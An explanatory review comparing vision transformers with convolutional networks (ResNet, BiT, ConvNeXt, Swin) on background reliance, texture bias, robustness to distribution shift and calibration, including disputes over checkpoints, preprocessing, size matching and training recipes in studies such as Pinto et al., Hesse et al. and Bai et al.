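# Vision transformers and convolutional networks compared on background reliance, texture bias, robustness to new data and calibration

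## The two kinds of network and the four properties compared

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "Indian elephant". Since about 2012 the most accurate classifiers have been neural networks, which learn to tell a cat from an elephant through training rather than from hand-written rules. During training, the network predicts labels for a large number of pictures that people have already labelled. After each batch, an optimiser adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the correct labels for those pictures would get slightly higher scores.

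For most of that time, nearly all image classifiers were convolutional networks (CNNs), which build features by sliding small learned filters over the image. In 2020 the vision transformer (ViT) became a serious rival. It cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called self-attention to exchange information between all of them. Researchers have since compared the two kinds of network on accuracy and on four other properties: how much they depend on the background, whether they classify by texture or by shape, how accurate they stay on images unlike their training data, and whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

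### How a convolutional network labels an image

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for both families, contains 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The standard convolutional design of the past decade is the ResNet, which *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced in several depths. One of these, ResNet-50, has 50 layers.

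The first layer holds 64 filters, each a grid of weights that covers 7 by 7 pixels. At every position the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. A filter whose weights suit a vertical edge gives a large number wherever the photograph has one. The filters move two pixels at a time, so the output is a grid of 112 by 112 positions with 64 numbers at each. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood and shrinks the grid to 56 by 56.

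Later layers do the same thing to the output of earlier ones, in blocks of three. The middle layer of each block has 3 by 3 filters. The layers before and after it have 1 by 1 filters, which recombine the numbers at a single position without using its neighbours. Over four stages the grid shrinks from 56 positions a side to 28, 14 and finally 7, while the count of numbers at each position grows from 256 to 2,048. Each number also depends on a wider area of the picture as depth increases, from 7 by 7 pixels after the first layer to 11 by 11 after the pooling step and 19 by 19 after the next 3 by 3 filter. In the last stage neighbouring positions lie 32 pixels apart, so a single 3 by 3 filter adds 64 pixels to the width of the area. The final numbers can in principle depend on the whole picture. However, in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner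 and colleagues (2021) measured which pixels actually influence a given number in a ResNet, and found that the area is highly local in the early layers and grows gradually.

ResNets also have shortcut connections, which add the input of each block of layers to its output. The block then only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks much easier to train.

At the end, the network averages each of its 2,048 features over the 49 remaining positions. A last layer turns these averages into 1,000 scores, one per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 100%. The network's label is the class with the largest number, and that number is its confidence in that label.

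### How a vision transformer labels the same image

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Their ViT-B/16 is the "base" size, with 86 million weights. It divides the photograph into 14 rows of 14 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, and processes the 196 patches much as a language model processes the words of a sentence.

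Each patch holds 768 colour values. A learned projection turns them into a vector of 768 numbers (the two counts happen to be equal at this size), and the network adds a second learned vector that depends on the patch's position. Without this second vector, the network would have no information about how the patches were arranged. The network also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front. It starts out the same for every image and collects information for the final answer.

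The 197 vectors then pass through 12 layers, each of which begins with self-attention. Suppose one patch shows the ear of a cow. The network computes three shorter vectors from that patch's vector, called the query, key and value, and does the same for every other vector. It compares the ear patch's query with all 197 keys, including the patch's own, and turns the similarities into weights that add up to one. The ear patch's new content is the weighted average of all the values, so the patches that match its query most closely contribute the most, wherever they are in the picture. Each layer of ViT-B/16 runs 12 of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own learned way of computing queries, keys and values. The second half of the layer is a small ordinary network that processes each vector separately. Shortcut connections run around both halves, as in a ResNet.

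After the twelfth layer, the model uses only the class token. A final layer turns it into 1,000 scores, and softmax turns those into percentages, as before.

Both designs end the same way, but information travels through them differently. After training, a convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image, and it combines only neighbouring positions. Self-attention computes its averaging weights from each image and can combine positions any distance apart. The convolutional design also builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object is still the same object when it shifts position. A vision transformer has very little of this built in. As Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, its position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout when training begins, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. In transformers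 trained on a very large dataset, Raghu and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers average over nearby patches while others already draw on the whole image.

### Three later designs

Swin is one of three more names that come up in almost every comparison. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as a transformer that restricts self-attention to windows of 7 by 7 patches and shifts the windows from layer to layer so that information can cross their borders. It starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels and merges neighbouring patches in deeper layers, so its grids shrink in the same sequence as a ResNet's.

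*Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) introduced BiT, a family of large ResNets pretrained on large datasets. The largest has 152 layers, each four times the usual width. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that adopts design choices from transformers but does not use self-attention.

The two families therefore overlap in design. Swin is a transformer that restores some of the locality of convolution, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that resembles Swin in nearly everything except attention.

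### Datasets, pretraining and the training recipe

A network starts with more or less random weights, so it cannot classify images before training. How it behaves afterward depends on the training images and procedure.

The usual benchmark is ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. "ImageNet accuracy" means the share of the validation images that a classifier labels correctly. The 1,000 classes come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes.

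Researchers train many of the networks in this literature twice. They first pretrain the network on a large dataset such as ImageNet-21k. They then replace its last layer, which has thousands of outputs, with a new one that has 1,000, and continue training on ImageNet-1k. This second round, called fine-tuning, takes less computation than pretraining, and one pretrained network can be fine-tuned for many tasks. Pretraining can improve accuracy considerably. Kolesnikov and colleagues report that their largest ResNet reached 81.3% on ImageNet-1k when trained on that dataset alone, and 85.4% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

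The training recipe is everything about training other than the architecture and the data. It includes the optimiser, the number of passes through the data, augmentation (random changes to the training images, so that the same picture rarely appears twice) and regularisation (measures that make the network less likely to memorise the images). For example, in their work on ConvNeXt, Liu and colleagues first trained an unaltered ResNet-50 the way people had come to train transformers. They ran 300 passes instead of 90 and switched to the AdamW optimiser. They also blended training images with one another, erased random parts of them, and used label smoothing, which sets the target for the right class slightly below 100%. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8% with no change to the architecture.

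Training produces a checkpoint, a set of trained weights that its makers often publish for others to use. Most comparisons of the two families test published checkpoints because training large networks from scratch is expensive. For instance, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, took most of theirs from timm, a public library of image models. But each checkpoint combines an architecture, a dataset and a training recipe, so a difference between two checkpoints could come from any of the three.

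### The four properties

**Background reliance.** If most training photographs of cows show them on grass, a network can do well at labelling cows by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of such unintended solutions, gives the example of a classifier that mislabels a cow on a beach because the familiar background is missing. For *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, van Horn and Perona built a dataset from twenty camera traps that monitor wild animals. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes between pictures, and a network that has learned the background along with the animal may be of little use at a new site.

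**Texture and shape.** *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) includes a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. In an ordinary photograph, shape and texture indicate the same class, so one cannot tell which of them the classifier used. In this picture they conflict, so the answer "cat" indicates a decision by shape and the answer "elephant" a decision by texture. Texture here means any region that has much the same statistics throughout, such as fur or a picture filled with many bottles side by side.

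**Robustness to distribution shift.** A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a network was trained on and the images it sees later. For example, a network trained on photographs may have to label a pencil sketch of a cat, which lacks the colours, surface textures and background of a photograph. Fog, rain, camera noise and unusual viewpoints are milder shifts. A robust network keeps most of its accuracy under such shifts.

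The properties overlap somewhat. A network may fail on a sketch because it relied on texture, which the sketch lacks, or because line drawings in general are unfamiliar to it. Geirhos and colleagues noticed this problem in their own tests with outlines and silhouettes, so they made pictures like the elephant-skinned cat, which keep the general look of natural images.

**Calibration.** A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the images that it labels with 80% confidence, about 80% of the labels should be correct. If only 60% are, the classifier is overconfident, and if 95% are, it is underconfident. A classifier can be well calibrated without being very accurate, and someone who has to decide which labels to check by hand may prefer such a classifier to a more accurate one that reports 99% confidence for every label.

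### Why ImageNet accuracy hides them

People often choose a classifier by its ImageNet accuracy alone, but that score is a poor measure of all four properties. The validation images come from the same kind of source as the training images, so their cows also mostly stand on grass, and a network that detects grass can still label them correctly. Their cats have cat fur, so a network can classify them correctly by either texture or shape. Few of the images differ systematically from the training data, so the score gives almost no information about accuracy on images that do. Accuracy also depends only on whether the top label is right, not on the network's confidence in it.

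Two classifiers can therefore have the same accuracy and still differ in all four properties. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) studied this possibility in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* by comparing a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt of about the same size. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, and both had an accuracy of 85.5%.

Whether vision transformers and convolutional networks differ on these four properties is a separate question from whether the architecture causes any difference. Pinto and colleagues observe that when transformers do better, people tend to credit self-attention, more or less explicitly, because they expect a network that can relate distant parts of an image to learn more robust features than one that builds up from small neighbourhoods. That conjecture is reasonable, but a gap between two checkpoints isn't enough to establish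 it, because the transformer may also have been trained on more data or with a newer recipe. If self-attention is responsible, users have to switch to a transformer to get the better behaviour, but if the data or the recipe is responsible, retraining the convolutional network might work just as well.

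## Three views of how the two families differ

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from comparing the two families. Some hold that transformers are more robust, less tied to texture and better calibrated. Others find that recently designed convolutional networks do just as well, and that transformers have the same weaknesses. Still others think architecture gets too much attention, because the training data, recipe and objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve) affect these properties more than the choice of family. These positions overlap, and results from the largest study so far support two of them.

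### Transformers are more robust

Most opinion in the first years after ViT appeared favoured transformers. Pinto and colleagues, reviewing the literature in 2022, called the agreement "almost unanimous". Earlier studies had credited transformers with better calibration, better accuracy under distribution shift, and better detection of images from outside the training classes. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* that transformers depend less on texture. According to Vishniakov and colleagues, that conclusion came from comparing ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small early transformer. Zhang and colleagues (2022) also favoured transformers in *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*.

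Paul and Chen (2021) concluded in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* that ViT is inherently more robust than convolutional networks. Earlier work had already linked attention to robustness in vision networks. They compared ViT with BiT, a convolutional network pretrained in much the same way, on datasets such as ImageNet-21k and with long schedules, which makes ViT's advantage harder to attribute simply to more data. They also list the remaining differences in training. ViT was trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, while BiT was trained with an older optimiser and no dropout.

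They tested both on six variants of ImageNet:

- photographs with artificial corruptions, such as changed contrast
- photographs with slighter perturbations
- artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes
- unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong
- objects from outside the 1,000 classes, which ought to receive low confidence
- objects pasted onto other backgrounds

Paul and Chen judge that ViT did better than BiT on all six tests, often with fewer weights. They attribute its advantage on corrupted images to better pretraining and to self-attention. They also suggest that self-attention might help with the misleading photographs, because many of these contain several objects but carry only one label, and earlier researchers had identified self-attention as important for handling such pictures. They then ran six more experiments to look for the source of the robustness, for example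 by masking parts of the images and testing sensitivity to high-frequency artefacts.

A similar argument applies to texture. Fur is recognisable from a small patch, so texture may be easier for a network built on local filters to learn. Vishniakov and colleagues suggest this may be why their ConvNeXt used texture more than their ViT, though they prefer ConvNeXt on most other grounds. They also report that *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) attributed differences in calibration mainly to architecture.

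*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) provides the best current evidence for a transformer advantage. It reports how 326 publicly available networks did on the same tests of nine qualities. Three of these are robustness to adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image, computed to fool the network), to corruptions, and to images from other domains, such as sketches. The other six are ImageNet accuracy, the number of weights, how evenly the network treats the 1,000 classes, calibration, independence from the background, and shape bias.

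The comparison between the families uses only some of the 326 models. It excludes every convolutional network proposed before 2020, because ViT dates from that year, and so leaves out the plain ResNets that earlier studies had compared with transformers. It compares a convolutional network with a transformer only if their sizes differ by no more than a million weights. It also includes equal numbers of networks from each family for each kind of training setup so that, for instance, one family does not contain more adversarially trained networks than the other.

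Hesse and colleagues give the size of this comparison as 46, which appears to mean 46 entries for each family. The convolutional entries probably include repeats. According to the appendix that lists the models, one model can appear several times if it is the counterpart of several others, and some convolutional networks seem to. A network that matched three transformers in size would then count three times in the average, and a significance test that treated the repeats as independent would overstate how certain the difference is.

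In this subset, the two families have the same average accuracy, and transformers do better on almost everything else. The equal accuracy strengthens the case for transformers, because most of the other qualities improve with accuracy across the full collection. If the transformers had been more accurate, their lead on those qualities would have been hard to interpret.

However, Hesse and colleagues do not attribute the result to self-attention or any other cause. They urge caution about it because they had less control over other variables in this comparison than in their others. The leads on calibration and shape bias are also not statistically significant, even at the loosest of their three thresholds.

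### Modern convolutional networks do as well

Pinto and colleagues object that the early studies compared transformers with weak convolutional networks. ConvNeXt did not exist yet, so researchers used ResNets or BiT. They say that Zhang and colleagues used only very simple convolutional networks, and that another group compared transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k with convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1k.

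They also question some of the measures. Paul and Chen scored the detection of unfamiliar images by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on whether the familiar or the unfamiliar images count as the positive class. Pinto and colleagues show that the gap between a BiT and a ViT can look large or small depending on that choice.

In their own study, Pinto and colleagues compared 13 published checkpoints: six BiT, three ConvNeXt, two ViT and two Swin, ranging from 25 million to 936 million weights. All had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. They kept each family's standard recipe to compare each at its best. They measured reliance on background and texture, as well as accuracy and calibration on the ordinary validation images and on four shifted datasets. They also measured how well each network's uncertainty can be used to detect unfamiliar images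 and the network's own mistakes.

They found that neither family was better overall. ConvNeXt depended on the background less than the transformers did, and Swin depended on texture more than ConvNeXt did. Which family was better calibrated under distribution shift depended on the dataset.

They also tested what the networks learn when an easy cue and a hard one both indicate the correct label. Each picture combined a handwritten digit with a small colour photograph, and during training either half was enough to predict the label. Both families relied on the digit and largely ignored the photograph. Self-attention lets a network combine information from the whole picture, but training doesn't require it to do so when one part is enough.

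Pinto and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt may be robust because of smaller components it took from transformers, such as the activation function and the type of normalisation. They call this speculation, since too much else varies between the models. They also say their conclusions rely heavily on ConvNeXt. The BiT models in the same study did much worse on several tests, so the claim that convolutional networks now match transformers applies only to the best recent designs.

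Vishniakov and colleagues agree that comparing transformers with ResNet was unfair, because the transformers usually had both a newer training recipe and newer components. They compare only four models, but match them closely. Two are the ConvNeXt and ViT of equal accuracy described earlier, which are supervised, meaning they were trained on images with class labels. The ViT is a DeiT3 checkpoint, which has the ViT-B/16 architecture and an improved training recipe. The other two models have the same two architectures but were trained with CLIP.

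CLIP is trained on images paired with text, such as captions from the web, instead of class labels. Two networks are trained together, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a text. The objective rewards similar vectors for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar vectors for an image and another image's caption. The trained model can classify images without fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot classification. The text network turns each of the 1,000 class names into a vector, and the predicted class is the one whose vector is closest to the image's vector.

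Both CLIP models were trained on the same collection of image-text pairs, LAION-400M. Better CLIP transformers trained on larger collections were available, but Vishniakov and colleagues could not find ConvNeXt counterparts for most of them. The two networks in each pair have nearly the same accuracy, similar computing needs, and between 87 and 89 million weights each. However, the CLIP pair has an ImageNet accuracy of only about 67%, far below that of the supervised pair. Because Vishniakov and colleagues used published checkpoints, they also could not control the number or quality of each network's training images.

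They tested the four models without training the networks themselves any further. Besides shape bias, calibration and robustness, they looked at the kinds of mistakes the models made, performance on computer-generated images, how well the features transfer to other tasks, and sensitivity to shifting, rescaling and changes of resolution. They conclude that supervised ConvNeXt is better than supervised ViT on most of these, while ViT has the higher shape bias. Their conclusion about robustness is stronger than their discussion of the results, which describes ViT and ConvNeXt as similar on average.

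### Training matters more than the family

Hesse and colleagues also supply much of the evidence for this view. They compared 14 convolutional networks and 16 transformers trained on ImageNet-1k with the same or nearly the same models trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. The larger dataset improved most of the nine qualities in both families, especially accuracy, calibration and robustness to corruptions. They suggest that more data leads to more general features that fit the training images less closely. However, the transformers became less robust to adversarial attacks.

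This comparison is better designed than the one between families, where matching the number of weights removes only one of many differences. Both sides use nearly the same architecture, so an improvement is easier to attribute to the training.

Other changes to training have large effects too. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it, raised shape bias by far more than the average difference between the two families, but reduced accuracy somewhat. Longer training also increased shape bias. Hesse and colleagues present this as confirming a result in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020). But the same long training recipes made networks less robust to corruptions and to images from other domains, so a newer recipe can improve one property and worsen another.

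Hesse and colleagues also ranked all 326 networks by a combined score, the weighted average of how many standard deviations a network lies above or below the mean on each quality. The top five are three transformers and two convolutional networks. Four of them began with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels, and the fifth learned from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images.

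Vishniakov and colleagues make a related argument about calibration, suggesting that training data and objective may matter more than architecture. Their CLIP models were much more overconfident than supervised models with the same architectures. The two groups differed in both data and objective, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each. The CLIP models also weren't fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, which might have affected their calibration. The comparison does show that two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly in calibration.

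Transformers could still have a small advantage with equal data, even if data accounts for most of the variation among published networks. In the full collection of Hesse and colleagues, more of the newer transformers were trained on ImageNet-21k, while most convolutional networks were trained on ImageNet-1k. Averages over the whole collection would therefore partly reflect the effect of data.

### Where the views part

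**Background.** Paul and Chen say that ViT copes better than BiT when the background changes. In their results, ViT is more accurate on pictures with a swapped background, whether the new background comes from the object's own class or from another. But ViT's accuracy also drops more than BiT's when the background comes from another class instead of the object's own, and this drop is the usual measure of reliance on the background. Using the same measure, Pinto and colleagues find that ConvNeXt relies least on the background, while Hesse and colleagues find that transformers rely on it less than convolutional networks on average.

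**Texture.** Researchers who think convolutional networks have caught up disagree about texture bias. Vishniakov and colleagues accept that ViT has the higher shape bias, at least among supervised models. Pinto and colleagues find large differences among transformers, with the large ViT well ahead of ConvNeXt and both Swins behind ConvNeXt. They also use a different measure, the share of all pictures with conflicting shape and texture that a network labels by shape. Shape bias leaves out the pictures for which the network names neither the shape nor the texture.

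**Accuracy under shift.** Paul and Chen, like Hesse and colleagues, find an advantage for transformers, while Pinto and colleagues find none over ConvNeXt. They may disagree partly because they use different measures. Hesse and colleagues divide each network's accuracy on unfamiliar images by its accuracy on ordinary ones, while Pinto and colleagues report accuracy on the unfamiliar images alone. The result also depends on which convolutional network is compared. One popular test set consists of photographs selected because ResNets misclassified them, which puts BiT, itself a ResNet, at a disadvantage.

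**Calibration.** On ordinary ImageNet images, the ViT-B/16 that Pinto and colleagues tested is better calibrated than the base-size ConvNeXt. But the supervised ViT-B/16 that Vishniakov and colleagues tested is worse calibrated than a ConvNeXt of the same size. The two transformers share an architecture and were both pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but their training recipes differ, which makes it harder to attribute calibration mainly to the family.

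Researchers disagree about how to compare the two families fairly. Hesse and colleagues match networks by number of weights, and Vishniakov and colleagues match them by accuracy as well. Pinto and colleagues doubt that the number of weights measures what a network can do, and they compare each family's strongest published models. They also reject training both families with the same recipe, since it can put one at a disadvantage. Even with the same data, averaging over dozens of networks can favor a different family than comparing only the best few.

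Paul and Chen treat self-attention as a cause of robustness. Pinto and colleagues answer that Swin has self-attention and still relies heavily on texture, and that ConvNeXt matches transformers on many tests without self-attention. Hesse and colleagues find that transformers are ahead on average but leave the cause open. None of the three broad comparisons pairs two networks that differ only in whether they use self-attention.

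## What counts as a fair comparison

Researchers don't have a pair of networks that differ only in self-attention, so they have to decide which other differences to remove. They choose a checkpoint to represent each architecture, a way to prepare the test images, and a definition of size for matching the networks. They also decide whether to train both families with the same recipe or let each keep its own. Any of these choices can change which family looks better on tests such as those for background reliance and calibration.

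### Which checkpoint represents the architecture

Pinto et al. and Vishniakov et al. both compared a ViT-B/16 with a base-size ConvNeXt. The ConvNeXt has an ImageNet accuracy of 85.5% in both studies, but the ViT-B/16 has 78.0% in the first and 85.5% in the second, so the ConvNeXt starts with a 7.5-point lead in the first study and no lead in the second. The known difference between the two transformers is the training recipe, since Vishniakov et al. used the newer DeiT3 checkpoint.

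Random variation between training runs is very unlikely to explain a gap of this size. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained a ResNet-50 with 100 different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the images. The standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy across these runs was only about 0.1 percentage points.

The ViT-B/16 that Pinto and colleagues tested also looks weak beside their other models. Their ViT-L/16 is 6.4 points more accurate, while going from base to large adds only 0.8 points for ConvNeXt, 1.1 for Swin, and 1.5 for ViT trained with the DeiT3 recipe. They had little chance to use that recipe, because the DeiT3 paper appeared at the same 2022 conference as theirs. Still, a comparison using their ViT-B/16 is weaker evidence about vision transformers than one using their ViT-L/16.

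The choice of checkpoint affects more than accuracy. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut test images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy local shapes, such as the outline of an ear. A ResNet-50 trained with a basic recipe kept 28% of its usual accuracy on the shuffled images, while one trained with the recipe of Wightman and colleagues kept 62%. ConvNeXt kept 61% and ViT 64%, so the training recipe made a far larger difference in this test than the model family did. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from modern augmentation that resembles the test.

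### How the test images are prepared

Photographs come in many sizes, so they are resized and cropped before the network receives them. For their main results, Pinto and colleagues resized every image to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out the central 224 by 224, and rescaled the colour values. The timm library, which supplied their checkpoints, comes with a different recommended procedure for each model. Pinto and colleagues didn't use those procedures because they wanted to evaluate all models in the same way. They also argued that tuning the procedure for each model would require extra validation data to avoid fitting it to the test set.

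In an appendix, Pinto and colleagues repeated the tests with the recommended procedures. The table gives some of the results, with the common procedure first. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence, so lower is better. ImageNet-A is the set of photographs selected because ResNets misclassified them.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ECE on ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
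|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 74.0 → 80.1 | 3.5 → 1.6 | 11.0 → 26.9 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 78.2 → 84.5 | 9.4 → 6.3 | 30.8 → 58.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5 → 85.5 | 2.9 → 2.9 | 52.6 → 52.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.0 → 77.9 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 24.2 → 23.3 |
| Swin-B | 84.7 → 84.8 | 8.4 → 8.5 | 49.7 → 49.9 |

The BiT models improved a great deal, while the others barely changed. Calibration error fell by half or more for five of the six BiT models. On ImageNet-A, the smallest BiT's accuracy rose from less than half that of ViT-B/16 to slightly above it. (Its new accuracy is 26.89% in the paper's table. The running text gives 38.98%, which is the figure for ImageNet-R.) But the same model became slightly less accurate on sketches and on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions.

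A plausible reason for the change is that resizing and cropping alter the apparent size of objects, and a network may do best when that size is about the same as in training.

Pinto and colleagues rejected a shared training recipe as unfair, but they used a shared preprocessing procedure that put BiT at a disadvantage. This partly explains BiT's poor results in their main tables. With the recommended preprocessing, the largest BiT is about as accurate on ImageNet as ViT-L/16, which scores 84.3%. Pinto and colleagues say that their conclusions about ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin still hold, and their results support this.

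The image size used in fine-tuning matters too. Pinto and colleagues also tested versions of ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin fine-tuned on images of 384 by 384 pixels. On ImageNet-A, ConvNeXt-L leads ViT-L/16 by 11.9 points at 224 pixels but by only 3.5 at 384. Comparing the 384-pixel ViT-L/16 with the 224-pixel ConvNeXt-L would put the transformer ahead by 4.8 points.

### What counts as the same size

Counting weights, also called parameters, is the simplest way to match two networks for size, but it works badly because a network can use the same weight many times. Pinto and colleagues give the example of ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16, which have 307 and 305 million parameters. ViT-L/32 cuts a 224-pixel image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and ViT-L/16 cuts it into 196 patches of 16 by 16. Each layer applies the same weights to every patch, so four times as many patches need about four times as much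 arithmetic. ViT-L/32 needs about 15 billion operations (15 GFLOPs) for one image, and ViT-L/16 needs about 61 billion.

More parameters don't reliably make a network better. According to Pinto and colleagues, earlier work had found ViT-L/32 less accurate and less robust than a base-size ViT with less than a third as many parameters. Their largest BiT has 936 million parameters, compared with 232 million for the next largest, but is only 0.2 points more accurate on ImageNet. ConvNeXt-B has 88 million and outperforms the largest BiT on almost every test. Pinto and colleagues also tried replacing the parameter count with two mathematical measures of a network's complexity. Neither worked across families, and for Swin-B both changed drastically depending on whether the network had been pretrained.

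Paul and Chen claim that a ViT is more robust than a comparable BiT "with fewer parameters". They report that the ViT has 28.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A, 4.3 times the BiT's. This claim is weaker if extra parameters do little for BiT, because having fewer is then not much of a disadvantage for ViT. The ratio may also depend on preprocessing, since changing it about doubled the ImageNet-A accuracy of every BiT that Pinto and colleagues tested.

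Counting operations is better for some purposes, but *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) argues that no single measure of efficiency is enough, and gives examples in which the ranking of models reverses between one measure and another. *Vision Transformers in 2022* (2022) reports that, of four transformers, CaiT-S/36 had the fewest parameters and needed the fewest operations but was the slowest, at 24 images per second. ViT-L/16 processed 31.5 images per second with more than four times as many parameters. CaiT-S/36 is probably slower because it has 36 layers and has to compute them one after another.

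Hesse and colleagues defend the parameter count as a rough measure. Across their 326 models, the rankings by parameters, memory and number of operations agree closely, with correlations above 0.85. The parameter count is therefore good enough for sorting a large collection of networks by the computing resources they need. Two particular networks with equal counts may still not be comparable, and Hesse and colleagues advise caution.

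Parameter count is an imperfect measure, but a threefold difference in it is hard to ignore. Burgert and colleagues list ConvNeXts with 29 million parameters beside a ViT and a DeiT with 87 million each and a Swin with 88 million. In their test with shuffled pieces, DeiT kept 73% of its accuracy, Swin 71% and the original ConvNeXt 61%. The difference could come from the architecture family, the model size or the training recipe. Size is a serious possibility because Vishniakov and colleagues found that shape bias, a related property, rises considerably in larger models. The mismatch doesn't affect the main argument of Burgert and colleagues, for which they compare a ResNet-50 with a better-trained ResNet-50. It matters only to readers who use their table to compare the families.

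### One recipe for both families, or the best for each

The longest dispute is about training. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters with a ViT-B of about 86 million, and had trained the two on different data with different recipes. They instead compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of about 22 million parameters, and trained both on ImageNet-1k alone for 100 passes through the data.

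Bai and colleagues first trained each network with much of its usual recipe. For ResNet-50 they used SGD with momentum and little regularisation. For DeiT-S they used AdamW and three strong kinds of augmentation: RandAugment (random distortions), Mixup (blending two images) and CutMix (pasting part of one image into another). They removed three other ingredients of the standard DeiT recipe because these would have restrained the network too much in such a short training run. The two networks ended up almost equally accurate on ImageNet.

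They then trained ResNet-50 with the full DeiT-S recipe. Since that recipe might not suit ResNet-50, they also varied the learning-rate schedule, optimiser and augmentation to find its best combination. AdamW made it worse, and the best combination used the plain optimiser with RandAugment and Mixup. The table shows the results on ImageNet-A, on artificially corrupted images, and on Stylized-ImageNet, which removes local texture but keeps the overall shapes. It also includes a later check with 300 passes, in which all networks used the standard DeiT recipe.

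| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | Corruption error (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe, 100 passes | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe, 100 passes | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found, 100 passes | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S, 100 passes | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |
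| ResNet-50, 300 passes | 78.1 | 8.8 | 50.3 | 9.5 |
| ResNet-101, 300 passes | 80.2 | 17.6 | 45.8 | 11.9 |
| DeiT-S, 300 passes | 79.9 | 19.2 | 42.8 | 15.1 |

The better recipe closes about a third of the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on ImageNet-A and about half of it on the other two tests, but DeiT-S stays ahead on all three. Bai and colleagues chose the best recipe by its results on these same tests, which if anything favours ResNet-50. But ImageNet-A's photographs were selected in a way that puts ResNets at a disadvantage, so the other two tests are better evidence.

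Two further experiments by Bai and colleagues also suggest that the architecture, rather than the training recipe, explains the transformer's robustness. The first used distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs. A ResNet-50 that imitated DeiT-S reached only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S that imitated ResNet-50 reached 10.9%, compared with its teacher's 4.5%. In the second, they fed the output of a small ResNet into a small transformer. This hybrid was more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and Stylized-ImageNet, but less robust than DeiT-S. They conclude that the transformer's "self-attention-like" architecture is responsible, but that description covers the whole transformer design, so the results don't show which part of it matters.

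On adversarial attacks, Bai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. After adversarial training, DeiT-S classified 40.3% of attacked images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 32.3%. When they replaced ResNet-50's activation function, the simple operation that follows each layer's weighted sums, with the one DeiT-S uses, ResNet-50 also reached 40.3%. They count the activation function as part of the training recipe, though it is a small part of the architecture. Against another attack, which pastes textured patches onto the image, DeiT-S classified 47.7% of images correctly, and a ResNet-50 trained without strong augmentation classified 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with two strong augmentations, CutMix and RandAugment, raised its accuracy to 52.4%.

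Pinto and colleagues object to the whole design, arguing that Bai and colleagues made DeiT perform significantly worse than it can by cutting training from 300 passes to 100 and removing augmentation and regularisation. The results are therefore of limited use for choosing the most robust network available, since nobody would choose a transformer trained that way. They also regard DeiT and ResNet-50 as rather simple representatives of their families.

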